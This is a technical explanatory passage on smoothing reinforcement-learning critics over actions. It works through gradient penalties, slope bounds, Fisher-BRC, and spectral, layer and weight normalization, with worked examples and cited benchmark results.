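The weight λ sets the size of the penalty relative to the temporal-difference loss. The plain form penalises even a perfect critic. In the example, the true value 1 − a² has a mean squared slope of 4/3 over the range. The threshold form with K = 2 adds nothing to the loss for the true value and about 3.9λ for the bump, but the designer has to choose K without knowing how steep the true value is.

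Both forms need a second differentiation. Training first differentiates the critic with respect to the action to get the slope, then differentiates the size of that slope with respect to the weights. Software can avoid building the full table of mixed derivatives by using

∇θ ‖∇aQ‖² = 2 ∇θ( v · ∇aQ ), with v = ∇aQ held fixed

Training with the penalty needs roughly one more forward pass and two more backward passes through the network. The penalty works even for critics made of flat facets. For example, the critic Q = w₂ max(0, w₁a) has no curvature where w₁a is positive, but its slope there is w₁w₂, so the penalty is λw₁²w₂² and its derivative with respect to w₁ is 2λw₁w₂². The penalty gives no gradient to the units' bias terms, because they set where the facets meet, not how steep the facets are.

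*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies its penalty only at every fifth training step to reduce training time. A million steps took 173 minutes, compared with 160 minutes without the penalty and a second change to the algorithm.

### Why the penalty responds to a bump that the fit tolerates

Under uniform sampling, the bump adds only about 0.0044 to the mean squared error but about 5.6 to the mean squared slope, because it is so narrow. For a bell-shaped bump with standard deviation σ, the mean squared slope is 1/(2σ²) times the mean squared height, a factor of 1,250 at σ = 0.02 but only 12.5 at σ = 0.2. The wider bump from the earlier example adds ten times as much to the squared error as the narrow one, but it raises the critic's mean squared slope by only about 0.9, a sixth as much. A gradient penalty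 therefore affects narrow errors much more than broad ones.

The result also depends on where training evaluates the slope. The table gives the critic's mean squared slope in the example for four choices.

| Actions at which the penalty applies | Without the bump | With the bump |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the range | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Recorded actions (normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.40 |
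| An actor at the top of the bump, no noise | 1.4 | 0 |
| The same actor with noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 1.5 | 45 |

Sampling at recorded actions adds only 0.24 for the bump, because few recorded actions fall near it. Evaluating the penalty only at a deterministic actor's output (third row) is worse. The slope at the top of any smooth peak is zero, so the penalty has no effect once the actor has settled there. Adding a little noise solves this by putting many of the samples on the peak's steep sides.

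Uniform samples are less likely to hit a bump when the action has more torques. If a bump spans 4% of each of seven torque ranges, fewer than one in a billion uniformly sampled actions will land on it. Sampling near the actor's output then matters more, because it concentrates samples on the peaks that the actor can reach.

### What the penalty does to the rest of the landscape

Suppose the worst case, in which the bump is in the targets themselves, perhaps because an error in the next state's estimate put it there. A perfectly flexible critic that minimises the squared error plus the plain penalty, both under uniform sampling, satisfies

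Q − λQ″ = y

where y is the target as a function of the action and the slope of Q is zero at both ends of the range. With λ = 0.1, the bump shrinks from a height of 0.5 to about 0.04, and its slope is too gentle to reverse the slope of the hill. The critic has a single maximum, at a torque of about 0.01, and an actor that starts at 0.9 gets there. With λ = 0.001, the bump keeps about half its height and is still a local maximum.

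The penalty distorts the critic's values. Without any bump, λ = 0.1 lowers the critic's estimate at the best action from 1 to 0.85 and raises it at full torque from 0 to 0.43. The peak stays in the right place because this hill is symmetric, but bootstrapping passes most of the 0.15 underestimate on to earlier states.

The penalty also selects the least steep critic when several fit the data equally well. In the RetraQ example, the plain penalty selects u over u + 0.75v and u − 0.75v. If the recorded actions vary in some direction with standard deviation τ, the penalty leaves a linear critic with a fraction τ²/(τ² + λ) of its slope in that direction. RetraQ's filter multiplies the gradient by the same expression with σ² in place of λ. With λ = 0.1, the critic keeps 71% of its slope in a direction that the operator varied by 0.5 and 0.4% in a direction varied by 0.02, whether or not the slope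 is real.

### How large can an error be if both slopes are limited?

A limit on the critic's slope also limits its error at actions near the data. Let q be the true value, with slope at most L, and let the critic have slope at most K. Take a recorded action a₀ where the critic errs by at most ε, and another action a at distance d from it. The error at a splits into three parts:

|Q(a) − q(a)| ≤ |Q(a) − Q(a₀)| + |Q(a₀) − q(a₀)| + |q(a₀) − q(a)| ≤ Kd + ε + Ld

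So the error is at most ε + (K + L)d. In the worked example, with K = L = 2 and a perfect fit at the recorded actions, an error of 0.5 is possible only if the nearest recorded action is at least 0.5/4 = 0.125 away. Away from the ends of the range, this requires a gap between recorded actions at least 0.25 wide, three times the width of the bump. If the recorded actions are spread uniformly over the range, the chance that none lies within 0.125 of torque 0.6 is about 7% with 20 actions and about 0.1% with 50.

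This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of torques grows. With seven torques, a ball of radius 0.125 fills less than one part in 50 million of the action box, so almost any action the actor could choose is farther than that from the data. At a distance of 1, the bound is ε + 4, which exceeds the whole range of true values in this example. The bound is most useful when another part of the method, such as a penalty on the actor for leaving the recorded actions, keeps d small.

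A penalty reduces an average over sampled actions, so it doesn't enforce K everywhere, either. For example, the mean squared slope can be 1 even if the slope is 10 at 1% of those actions.

Even a strict limit on the slope leaves some spurious maxima in place. The slope of the rippled critic from earlier never exceeds 2 in the region where its false maxima lie, so a threshold penalty with K = 2 is zero there. The plain penalty shrinks a wave of frequency ω by a factor of 1 + λω². With λ = 0.1, that factor is about 1,000 for this ripple, so the penalty removes it almost completely.

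### From the average error to the error at the chosen action

The bound above needs the critic's error at a particular recorded action, but training only makes the average error small. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) proves a result that starts from the average error. Fitted Q-iteration trains the critic in rounds, each a full regression on targets that contain the previous critic's highest value in the next state.

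The difficulty is that the action with the highest value is a single point. Under Gaussian exploration noise, the chance of recording exactly that action is zero, so a critic could have a tiny average error and any error at all there. Haußmann and colleagues average the error over a small window of radius σ around the chosen action:

error at the chosen action ≤ √C × (root mean squared error on the data) + (largest change in the error within σ)

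C is the largest ratio between the density of the window-averaged action and the density of the data. A wider window lowers C but lets the error change more within it, so the best σ balances the two terms. For one torque and uniform data, C = 1/σ away from the ends of the range. If the critic and the true value have slopes of at most 2, the error changes by at most 4σ.

With the narrow bump's mean squared error of 0.0044, the best window is σ ≈ 0.04 and the bound is 0.49. The bound is somewhat loose, since the tallest error that fits these limits is a tent with sides of slope 4 and a height of 0.38. So at this quality of fit, a slope limit only reduces the possible error from 0.5 to 0.38. The limit helps more as the fit improves. If the mean squared error falls by a factor of 100, the tent can be only 0.08 high, while without a slope limit a thin enough spike could still have any height.

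The window has to cover every action dimension, so the result is much weaker for seven torques than for one. A hundredfold fall in the mean squared error lowers the bound by a factor of 4.6 with one torque but only 1.7 with seven. Haußmann and colleagues show that the loss of the final policy falls as N^(−1/(d+2)) with N transitions and d action dimensions, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the loss therefore takes 8 times as much data for one torque and 512 times as much for seven. They also prove that no learner can achieve a better exponent on the hardest problems of this kind. If the error's slope is also smooth, the exponent improves to 2/(d+4), and halving the loss with seven torques takes about 45 times as much data.

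The theorems assume that every region of states and actions keeps some minimum share of the data, that each transition is used in only one regression, and that the search for the best action is exact. So they don't cover replay buffers as SAC and TD3 use them, or an actor that follows gradients. The smoothness condition also applies to the error, so limiting the critic's slope helps only if the target is smooth too.

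### Fisher-BRC: penalising only the departure from the recorded behaviour

Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*, apply the plain penalty to one part of the critic. Their method, Fisher-BRC, first fits a density μ(a|s) to the recorded actions, then writes the critic as

Q(s,a) = O(s,a) + log μ(a|s)

Here O is a neural network, which they call the offset. The density is low far from the data, so log μ falls there and pulls the actor back. But the offset could learn to cancel log μ, and the critic would then be as free as an ordinary one. The critic's loss therefore adds

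λ · E[ ‖∇aO(s,a)‖² ], with λ = 0.1

at recorded states and at actions that the current stochastic actor samples.

The link to the *Fisher divergence* follows in two steps. This divergence compares two densities by their slopes:

F(p, μ) = E[ ‖∇a log p(a) − ∇a log μ(a)‖² ], with a drawn from p

Let p be the policy proportional to exp(Q), the distribution an entropy bonus moves the actor towards. Its normalising constant doesn't depend on the action, so ∇a log p = ∇aQ. Since Q = O + log μ, the difference ∇a log p − ∇a log μ equals ∇aO. A small penalty E[‖∇aO‖²] thus means that log p has nearly the same slopes as log μ, the log-density of the recorded behaviour. Strictly, the expectation should be over actions from p, but Kostrikov and colleagues use actions from the actor because sampling from p takes a lot of computation. In early trials, they saw no large difference when they used the recorded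 actions instead.

This penalty is zero when Q equals log μ plus a constant, not when Q is flat, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the recorded actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the penalty is computed on those same actions, and the true value is 1 − (a − 0.3)². With λ = 0.1, the learned offset, Q − log μ, has only 2/7 of the linear term and 1/6 of the quadratic term it needs to match the true value. The critic's peak is then at 0.008 instead of the true 0.3, so the actor almost copies the data. If every reward is 100 times larger and λ stays the same, the peak is at 0.32.

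Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate Fisher-BRC on a one-step task with actions between −1 and 1. The reward is |a| − 0.125 for actions within 0.25 of zero and minus infinity elsewhere, so the best actions are the two ends of this safe interval. The data are 1,000 actions sampled uniformly from the interval. They compare Fisher-BRC with BRAC, which fits an ordinary critic and subtracts a penalty from the actor's objective when the actor leaves the recorded behaviour. Depending on the weight of this penalty, BRAC's landscape had its optimum near 0 or far outside the interval. Fisher-BRC's landscape peaked at both ends of the interval for a range of λ. The task suits Fisher-BRC somewhat, because the fitted density is a Laplace distribution, whose logarithm has the same |a| shape as the reward. The gradient penalty also used actions sampled uniformly from the whole range, not an actor's choices.

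The Fisher-BRC experiments on D4RL used five seeds per dataset and compared the method with imitation, two versions of BRAC, a model-based planner (MBOP) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds loss terms that lower the critic's values at the actor's actions and raise them at recorded ones. A score of 100 matches an expert. On the medium-quality Hopper data, Fisher-BRC scored 99.4, and the best of the other methods scored 48.8. On Walker2d data from a replay buffer, it scored 41.8, and the others scored at most 16.8. It scored lower than BRAC on the medium HalfCheetah data (41.3 against 45.5) and lower than MBOP on the mixture of medium and expert HalfCheetah data (93.3 against 105.9, with standard deviations of 10 and 18). Training took 7.6 hours, including the fit of μ, compared with 16.3 for CQL.

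Without the penalty (λ = 0), the method collapsed on most tasks and some runs produced undefined numbers, so log μ alone wasn't enough to constrain the critic. With λ = 1, scores on expert data improved and scores on medium data fell, as expected when the policy is held closer to the recorded behaviour. None of these experiments plotted the critic's values across actions, so they don't show whether the penalty removed narrow peaks or broad overestimates.

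### Penalising only slopes above 1

Gao and colleagues apply the threshold form with K = 1 to the whole critic. They built offline datasets of mixed quality by replacing part of an expert dataset with transitions from a random policy. TD3+BC, which adds a term to TD3 that makes the actor imitate recorded actions, failed on Walker2d once about 30% of the data were random. They think the actor learns to prefer expert actions, so it moves away from the recorded actions in states that only the random policy visited. The critic has no data for the new actions and becomes extremely steep there, which pushes the actor farther away. They found that the failures coincided with a growing distance between the actor's choices and the recorded actions in the non-expert states.

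To justify the penalty, they give a theorem about the slope of the true value. Suppose that the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of action, and that a change in one action changes the policy's next action by at most a factor c < 1. With N action dimensions,

‖∇aQπ(s,a)‖ ≤ √N · L_r / (1 − γc)

The denominator comes from summing a geometric series, because the effect of a change in the action on the reward is multiplied by γc at each later step. For seven torques, γ = 0.99, c = 0.9 and L_r = 1, the bound is about 24, so the theorem doesn't support a threshold of 1 in particular.

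The conditions also fail to account for rewards that depend on the state. Suppose the next state equals the action, the reward is 10 times the state, and the policy always outputs 0. Then L_r and c are both zero, so the theorem gives a slope of zero. But raising the action by 1 raises the next reward by 10, so the true slope is 10γ. Rewards depend on the state in most robot tasks, such as the arm reaching for a cup, so the bound needs a further condition on how the reward and the dynamics change with the state.

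The second change, called constraint relaxation, weights the imitation term by the critic's value for the recorded action, so that the actor imitates poor actions less. The table gives Walker2d scores, with standard deviations, for both changes together. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is an offline method that trains its critic without evaluating unrecorded actions.

| Random share of data | TD3+BC | TD3+BC with both changes | Fisher-BRC | IQL |
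|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8 ± 20.3 | 104.1 ± 5.2 | 100.0 ± 16.0 | 105.2 ± 3.6 |
| 30% | 14.2 ± 21.7 | 104.3 ± 3.1 | 95.0 ± 25.8 | 102.9 ± 9.0 |
| 50% | 8.6 ± 16.3 | 104.4 ± 5.2 | 82.5 ± 26.0 | 92.2 ± 12.6 |
| 70% | 19.6 ± 23.0 | 100.2 ± 9.0 | 69.3 ± 33.7 | 67.6 ± 29.5 |

On Hopper, TD3+BC scored about 112 at every share of random data, so there was nothing to repair. On HalfCheetah with 70% random data, the changes raised TD3+BC's score from 67.6 to 99.8. On a simulated robot hand with 24 action dimensions, they raised its total over 16 datasets from 1,188 to 1,861, but IQL reached 1,963 without any gradient penalty. Fisher-BRC scored close to zero on the hand's mixed datasets for opening a door, hammering and relocating a ball. Gao and colleagues don't explain this, but the reason may be that Fisher-BRC relies on a density over the actions, which is hard to fit in 24 dimensions.

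When the penalty and the relaxation were tested separately, the penalty stabilised the critic and prevented complete failure with 30% or 50% random data, but scores returned to the expert level only when the relaxation was added. With 10% random data there was no collapse, and the relaxation worked without the penalty. With the penalty, the critic also gave higher values to expert actions than to random ones even while the actor was still performing badly, whereas without it the critic could fail to distinguish them even when the actor did well.

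The penalty worked about equally well at the actor's actions, at recorded actions and at random actions, which the main experiments used. In the bump example, these choices differ by large factors because the steep region is so narrow. The similar results suggest that the critics in these experiments were steep over much of the action space and not just on a few thin spikes, although Gao and colleagues didn't map the landscapes.

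### Penalties on the learned reward

The penalty in Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applies to a different network. Their agent imitates recorded expert behaviour and gets no reward from the task. Instead, a classifier D(s,a), the *discriminator*, estimates the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward is −log(1 − D). The critic then learns from this reward as usual. The penalty is

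λ · E[ (‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k)² ]

where the gradient covers the state and the action together. Unlike the threshold form, it also penalises slopes below k. Blondé and colleagues compare several distributions of state-action pairs at which to apply it, since the penalty limits the slope only near the sampled pairs.

They argue that the discriminator overfits by assigning high values to narrow regions around the expert's recorded actions, and that these peaks are the main cause of trouble when agents trained on the discriminator's reward learn from a replay buffer. The true value under this reward also has sharp peaks, so a critic that reproduces them is accurate. Penalizing the critic would make it less accurate, while penalizing the discriminator would change the reward that the critic's objective is based on.

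A limit on the reward's slope carries over to the critic's true value through a recursion. Suppose the reward changes by at most L_r per unit change of state and action, and such a change moves the next state and action by at most C. Then a slope limit K for the value has to satisfy K = L_r + γCK, which gives

K = L_r / (1 − γC)

With γ = 0.99, the value can be about 9 times as steep as the reward if C = 0.9, and 100 times as steep if C = 1. If γC reaches 1, the value can be arbitrarily steep. Blondé and colleagues call this growth *compounding variations*. *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar bound for the value of the best policy, but only for its slope over states, because the goal there is an agent that tolerates noisy observations.

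The penalty limits the slope of D, but the slope of the reward is ∇D/(1 − D). If D has a slope of 1, the reward has a slope of 2 where D = 0.5 and of 100 where D = 0.99. The reward can therefore stay steep around actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's with high confidence.

Blondé and colleagues found that, on their modest hardware, their agents learned nothing useful without a limit on the reward's slope. The gradient penalty worked better than the other regularisers they tried. They also discuss a later study of more than 500,000 trained agents, which confirmed that such penalties help but found that dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, often worked as well.

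### Penalties on slopes over states

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *HG2P*, penalise the critic itself, but for its slope over states and subgoals. In their method, one policy sets a subgoal, such as a position in a maze, and a second policy chooses the motor commands to reach it. The penalty applies to the second policy's critic:

λ · E[ max(0, ‖∇sQ‖ − B_s)² + max(0, ‖∇gQ‖ − B_g)² ]

Here g is the subgoal, and the commands come from the second policy. Gaussian noise added to the states and subgoals extends the penalty beyond the recorded ones. Training applies the penalty every fifth step and updates the critic five times per actor update, because the penalty slows the critic's learning.

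The thresholds vary. B_s contains the factor √n/(1 − γ), where n is the number of state variables, multiplied by the steepest slope of the subgoal policy in a batch. With 30 state variables, γ = 0.99 and a policy slope of 1, B_s is about 550, so the penalty would affect only extremely steep critics.

HG2P extends ACLG but replaces its penalty on the critic's slope over actions with one on its slope over states. ACLG's penalty took its threshold from a learned model of the environment, which Wang and colleagues consider too demanding for complex tasks. Their penalty doesn't limit the critic's slope over actions, because a critic that ignores the state has zero slope over states however many spikes it has over actions. They have a separate reason to limit slopes over states, since their planner uses the critic's estimates as distances between places in the maze. When Gao and colleagues moved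 their own penalty from actions to states, it performed much worse.

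## Do spectral and layer normalization make the critic smooth over actions?

A gradient penalty flattens the critic only near the actions where training applies the penalty. Spectral normalization rescales the network's weights, so its limit on the slope holds for every input, including actions far from the data. This guarantee requires limiting every layer, but most reinforcement-learning agents normalize only some of them. Layer normalization limits how high the critic's estimates can go, but that limit doesn't prevent them from changing steeply between actions.

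### How the layers limit the slope

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The *spectral norm* σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. The ReLU units after the layer never increase the distance between two inputs, and biases cancel out of the difference. So for a network with three layers,

Lipschitz constant ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × σ(W₃)

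*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced a method that divides every weight matrix W by its spectral norm σ(W), which makes each matrix's norm 1 and the Lipschitz constant of the whole network at most 1. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce images by following the gradient of a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger point out in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) that an actor learns from the critic's gradient in much the same way.

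Computing σ(W) exactly at every update would take too long, so training estimates it by *power iteration*:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and rescale the result to length 1. Call it u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Take the length of Wv as the estimate of σ(W).

Each round amplifies the direction that W stretches most, so v turns towards it. Suppose W stretches one input by 3 and another by 1, and v starts as an equal mix of the two. The estimate is 2.24 at first, 2.98 after one round and 3.00 after two. According to *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021), one round per update is enough if training keeps v between updates, because the weights change little each time. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so the layer's norm can be slightly above 1 after its weights are divided by the estimate.

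### A three-layer critic

A critic might have one state variable s, one torque a and no biases, and keep the two inputs separate until its last layer adds them.

| Layer | Multiplies the state path by | Multiplies the torque path by | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The critic is Q = 1.8 max(0, s) + 1.6 max(0, a). The product of the norms bounds its Lipschitz constant at 6, but the true constant is √(1.8² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.4, and the slope over the torque alone is at most 1.6. The bound is loose because layer 1 stretches the state most and layer 2 stretches the torque most, so no input gets both factors. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) notes that finding the exact constant of a large network is NP-hard, so there is no known fast way to compute it in general.

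Spectral normalization divides this critic by 6, which reduces its slope over the torque to 0.27. A factor of 3 comes from layer 1, where only the state had a large weight, and a factor of 2 comes from layer 2. Further training can rearrange the weights, but the squares of the slopes over the state and the torque can still add up to at most 1. For example, a critic with a slope of 0.8 over the state can have a slope of at most 0.6 over the torque.

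A limit of 1 on the critic's slope is also restrictive for ordinary returns. Suppose the critic takes in 17 state variables and 7 torques, each between −1 and 1. Two inputs can be at most 2√24 ≈ 9.8 apart, so the critic's estimates can differ by at most 9.8. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the true values can range from 0 to 100. The designer can scale down the rewards, or let each layer's norm go up to some λ above 1, which raises the bound for three layers to λ³. Gogianu and colleagues cite work on classifiers that resist adversarial inputs, where the best values of λ lay between 2 and 50. With three layers, that range of λ gives bounds from 8 to 125,000.

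*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) shows the same problem on a small classification task with points in two interlocking crescents. A four-layer network with a Lipschitz limit of 1 separated the crescents badly. Raising the limit to 10 or rescaling the inputs gave a much better fit. Rosca also used grid search to measure the steepest slope in each small neighbourhood of the input space. A gradient penalty smoothed the network mainly around the data, while spectral normalization smoothed it over a large part of the space. She considers the wider smoothing a drawback because it restricts the function where there are no data. It could be an advantage for a critic, since an actor can move to actions that the data don't cover.

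The guarantee fails if one layer is left unnormalized. In the example, if layers 1 and 2 are normalized but layer 3 has the weights 3.6 and 4.8, the result is exactly the original critic, with a slope of 1.6 with respect to torque. Larger weights in layer 3 could make it arbitrarily steep.

### Deeper networks for robot control

Bjorck and colleagues studied why agents for continuous control do badly with large networks. They used 15 simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each with camera images as input and a maximum score of 1,000. Their main agent was a version of SAC, trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. The large networks were built from Transformer blocks, each of which adds its output to its input and contains two linear layers and a layer normalization. The critic had four blocks and the actor two, in place of the usual two hidden layers.

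The large networks often did worse than the small ones, and sometimes failed completely. On one task where the large network failed (swinging up a pole on a cart), the large and small critics' losses started at the same scale, but the large critic's loss then rose dramatically. If overfitting were the cause, the large critic should have fitted the replay buffer better than the small one. The gradients of the large agent's actor and critic also grew during training and spiked, especially the actor's.

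Bjorck and colleagues blame the path of the actor's gradient, which passes back through every layer of the critic. Each layer can enlarge the gradient. If each multiplied it by 1.5, it would grow about 5 times after four layers and 26 times after eight. Spectral normalization should prevent this growth, so they applied it to every linear layer of the actor and the critic except the first and last. The table shows mean scores for a second agent, based on DDPG.

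| Task | Small network | Large network | Large network with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walking on two legs | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Balancing a pole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Standing on one leg | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reaching a target, easy version | 756 | 77 | 802 |

With the SAC-based agent, the large normalized network had a higher mean score than the small unnormalized one on all 15 tasks. On the cheetah running task, the mean rose from 503 to 709, and the standard deviation over seeds fell from 316 to 46. On the hardest tasks, scores still varied a great deal across seeds. For pendulum swing-up, the mean rose from 298 to 586, but the standard deviation was 353 for the small network and 381 for the large one.

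These results show that spectral normalization can make large actor-critic networks trainable, but not that it made the critic smooth over actions. The first and last layers were not spectrally normalized, so the critic's slope had no fixed limit. Even a residual block whose inner part has a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double the difference between two inputs, because it adds its input back, and four such blocks can multiply the difference by 16. Bjorck and colleagues plotted the gradients of the whole actor and critic networks, not the critic's slope over the action. They also normalized the actor, so the gain may not come from the critic alone.

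### Smoother functions or smaller steps?

Gogianu and colleagues proposed a different explanation based on agents that play Atari games. Their networks take the screen as input and output one value estimate for each joystick move. There is no actor and no slope over actions, so "smooth" in their work means smooth with respect to the state.

Normalizing every layer hurt these agents. Gogianu and colleagues say there is no reason to expect the true value to be smooth, because a few pixels can decide a game, as when a small change in the ball's position next to the paddle decides a point in Pong. They got the best results by normalizing only the layer with the most weights, usually the one before the output. Over 54 games, with scores scaled so that a human player gets 100, this raised the mean score of DQN (the standard agent for discrete actions) from 358 to 720 and the median from 119 to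 178. For C51, which predicts the distribution of returns, the mean rose from 779 to 1,073. Rainbow, which adds several other improvements to C51, had a mean of 855. They kept the settings already tuned for the unnormalized agents.

To test whether smoothness caused the gain, they then trained 2,400 agents with twelve network sizes on small versions of Atari games. For each agent, they recorded the network's steepest slope with respect to the state during 100,000 steps of play. Smoothness and score were only weakly related. In her thesis, Rosca, a co-author of that study, gives the rank correlations for four games as 0.13, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.45. Normalizing the second-to-last layer made the network smoother in about 75% of the settings. Normalizing another layer as well made it even smoother in only 57% to 60% of them.

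The experiments that separate the two explanations change one part of spectral normalization at a time. In a ReLU network whose biases are rescaled to match, dividing a layer by its norm ρ is the same as dividing the network's output by ρ. This changes both the function and the size of its updates. Gogianu and colleagues compared three variants:

- *DivOut* leaves the weights alone and divides the output by ρ. It performed like spectral normalization and failed where spectral normalization failed, so it is a fair stand-in.
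- *DivGrad* leaves the function alone and divides only the gradients by ρ before they reach the optimiser. It recovered the gain. It also improved DQN when ρ included the norms of all hidden layers, a setting in which spectral normalization failed to train.
- *MulEps* changes only one constant in the optimiser, Adam, and behaved much like DivGrad.

The constant matters because Adam takes steps of size

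Δ = η v / (√s + ε)

where v is a running average of the gradient and s a running average of its square. Dividing the gradient by ρ divides v and √s by ρ, and the step becomes η v / (√s + ρε). The weights' norms grow during training, so ρ grows and the steps shrink. Suppose √s is 0.001, ε is 0.0001 and ρ is 10. The step is then 45% smaller. With a gradient ten times weaker, it is 82% smaller.

DivGrad doesn't limit the slope and still gives the benefit, which is strong evidence that smoothness isn't needed for the gain in these games. Gogianu and colleagues also tuned a gradient penalty, which encourages smoothness without rescaling the updates as DivGrad does, and found that it usually hurt performance and at best made no difference.

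It is less clear whether these results apply to an actor that climbs the critic. The effect of ρ depends on a large ε, which is common in agents for Atari. With Adam's usual default of 10⁻⁸, ρ changes the step in the same example by only about 0.01%, so the critic's step size may explain less of the gain in continuous control. The actor's gradient also passes through the critic there, which is why Bjorck and colleagues call the two settings fundamentally different. DivGrad would not flatten the critic, and Rosca leaves actor-critic agents to further work. The gradient penalty's failure on Atari doesn't carry over, because that penalty acted on slopes over the state. Gao and colleagues' penalty also did much worse on those slopes than on slopes over actions.

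One could separate the explanations in continuous control by training Bjorck and colleagues' large critic with DivGrad instead of spectral normalization and keeping the actor the same. If the scores matched, a limit on the critic's slope would not be necessary to reach them. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

### A test with many agents

Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022), in *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of both effects. They trained teams of agents in StarCraft battles with sparse rewards of 10 points for each enemy killed, −10 for each unit lost, and 200 for a win or −200 for a loss. Their three-layer critic estimates the value of a state. Training uses that estimate to measure how well the actors' moves turned out, but the actors do not follow its gradient.

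In a battle of 27 marines against 30, normalizing the critic led to more wins, although the critic's gradients were about the same size with and without it. Mehta and colleagues attribute this gain to the change in step sizes, but they reached that explanation by elimination and did not test it with a method like DivGrad. In the corridor battle, where six units hold a narrow passage against 24, the ordinary critic's gradients exploded, and normalizing the middle layer kept them stable. Mehta and colleagues attribute the gain in this battle to the stable gradients.

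Normalizing the last layer gave the best results on the open maps and did badly on corridor. Mehta and colleagues think the passage on corridor makes the true value change abruptly, so a smooth critic can't represent it. This explanation fits Rosca's finding that normalizing the last layer hurt Atari agents, but Mehta and colleagues didn't measure how abruptly the value changes on either kind of map. The versions with a normalized last layer also rescaled the returns, while the version with a normalized middle layer did not. Each average covers only four seeds.

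Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU to the Rescue*, give a theoretical reason to limit the critic's slope over states. Their actor learns only from actions that turned out better than expected. They prove that this maximises a lower bound on the value plus an extra term, whose size is limited by the Lipschitz constant of the value function. Their critic takes in only the state, so the theorem does not limit slopes over actions.

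### Layer normalization caps the height

*Layer normalization* acts on a layer's outputs instead of its weights. For each input, it subtracts the mean of the layer's n outputs and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting list of n numbers always has length √n. If the last layer then applies ReLU and multiplies by weights w, the critic's estimate satisfies

|Q(s,a)| ≤ √n ‖w‖

for every state and action. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give this argument with ‖w‖ alone on the right, which holds if the normalized outputs have length 1. With 256 units and the standard version, the cap is 16 times higher, but it is still a cap.

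The cap keeps a ReLU critic's estimate from rising linearly beyond the data. Far from the data, a layer's outputs all grow in proportion, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels the growth and the estimate levels off. Ball and colleagues show this on the toy problem from earlier, in which a network is trained inside a small disc to predict the distance from the origin. With layer normalization, the output stays bounded outside the disc.

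They needed the cap because they trained SAC on batches that were half new experience and half previously recorded data, and on complex tasks the critic's estimates diverged. Layer normalization stopped the divergence and improved returns. They preferred it to a penalty on actions outside the recorded data because the agent learns online and may find better actions there. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) gives the same reason for using layer normalization.

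A cap on height doesn't limit the slope, and layer normalization can even create a narrow peak. Take a layer with four units whose outputs before normalization are

a − 0.6, 0.6 − a, 0.02, −0.02

Two are gentle straight lines in the torque a and two are constants. Their mean is zero, and their standard deviation is √(((a − 0.6)² + 0.02²)/2). At torque 0.6 the two lines vanish, the standard deviation is tiny, and the third unit is divided by it. If the last layer gives this unit a weight of 0.354 and ignores the others, the estimate is

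Q(a) = 0.5 × 0.02 / √((a − 0.6)² + 0.02²)

This is a peak of height 0.5 at torque 0.6. It falls to half its height within 0.035 on either side and has a slope of up to 9.6, although no line before normalization was steeper than 1. The cap for this network is √4 × 0.354 ≈ 0.71, which is above the peak's height. Added to the hill 1 − a², the peak would trap an actor much as the narrow bump in the earlier example did.

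The example shows what such a network can represent, but not what training usually produces. Two earlier results suggest that the cap does little for an actor in practice once estimates no longer diverge. On four D4RL datasets, layer normalization hardly moved the actions that maximised the critic, and these stayed near the limits of the action range. The large networks of Bjorck and colleagues had layer normalization in every block but still failed without spectral normalization.

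### Weight normalization and newer agents

*Weight normalization* divides a weight matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and multiplies it by a learned scale g. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the layer can stretch its input by at most g, though training can raise g. The division also weakens matrices that use many directions. A matrix that stretches 256 perpendicular directions equally ends up stretching each by g/16, while one that uses a single direction stretches it by g. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* argues that this encourages a network to lose useful features. Gogianu and colleagues found that their spectrally normalized agents lost features more slowly than the unnormalized ones, and took this as support for that argument.

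Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit the growth of both weights and features in an agent based on SAC. They report state-of-the-art results on 57 continuous-control tasks and further gains from larger networks. Their agent also predicts a distribution of returns and rescales the rewards, so the results don't isolate the effect of normalization. Fixing the length of weight vectors is also a weaker constraint than fixing the spectral norm, because a matrix with 256 rows of length 1 that all point the same way can stretch its input by a factor of 16.

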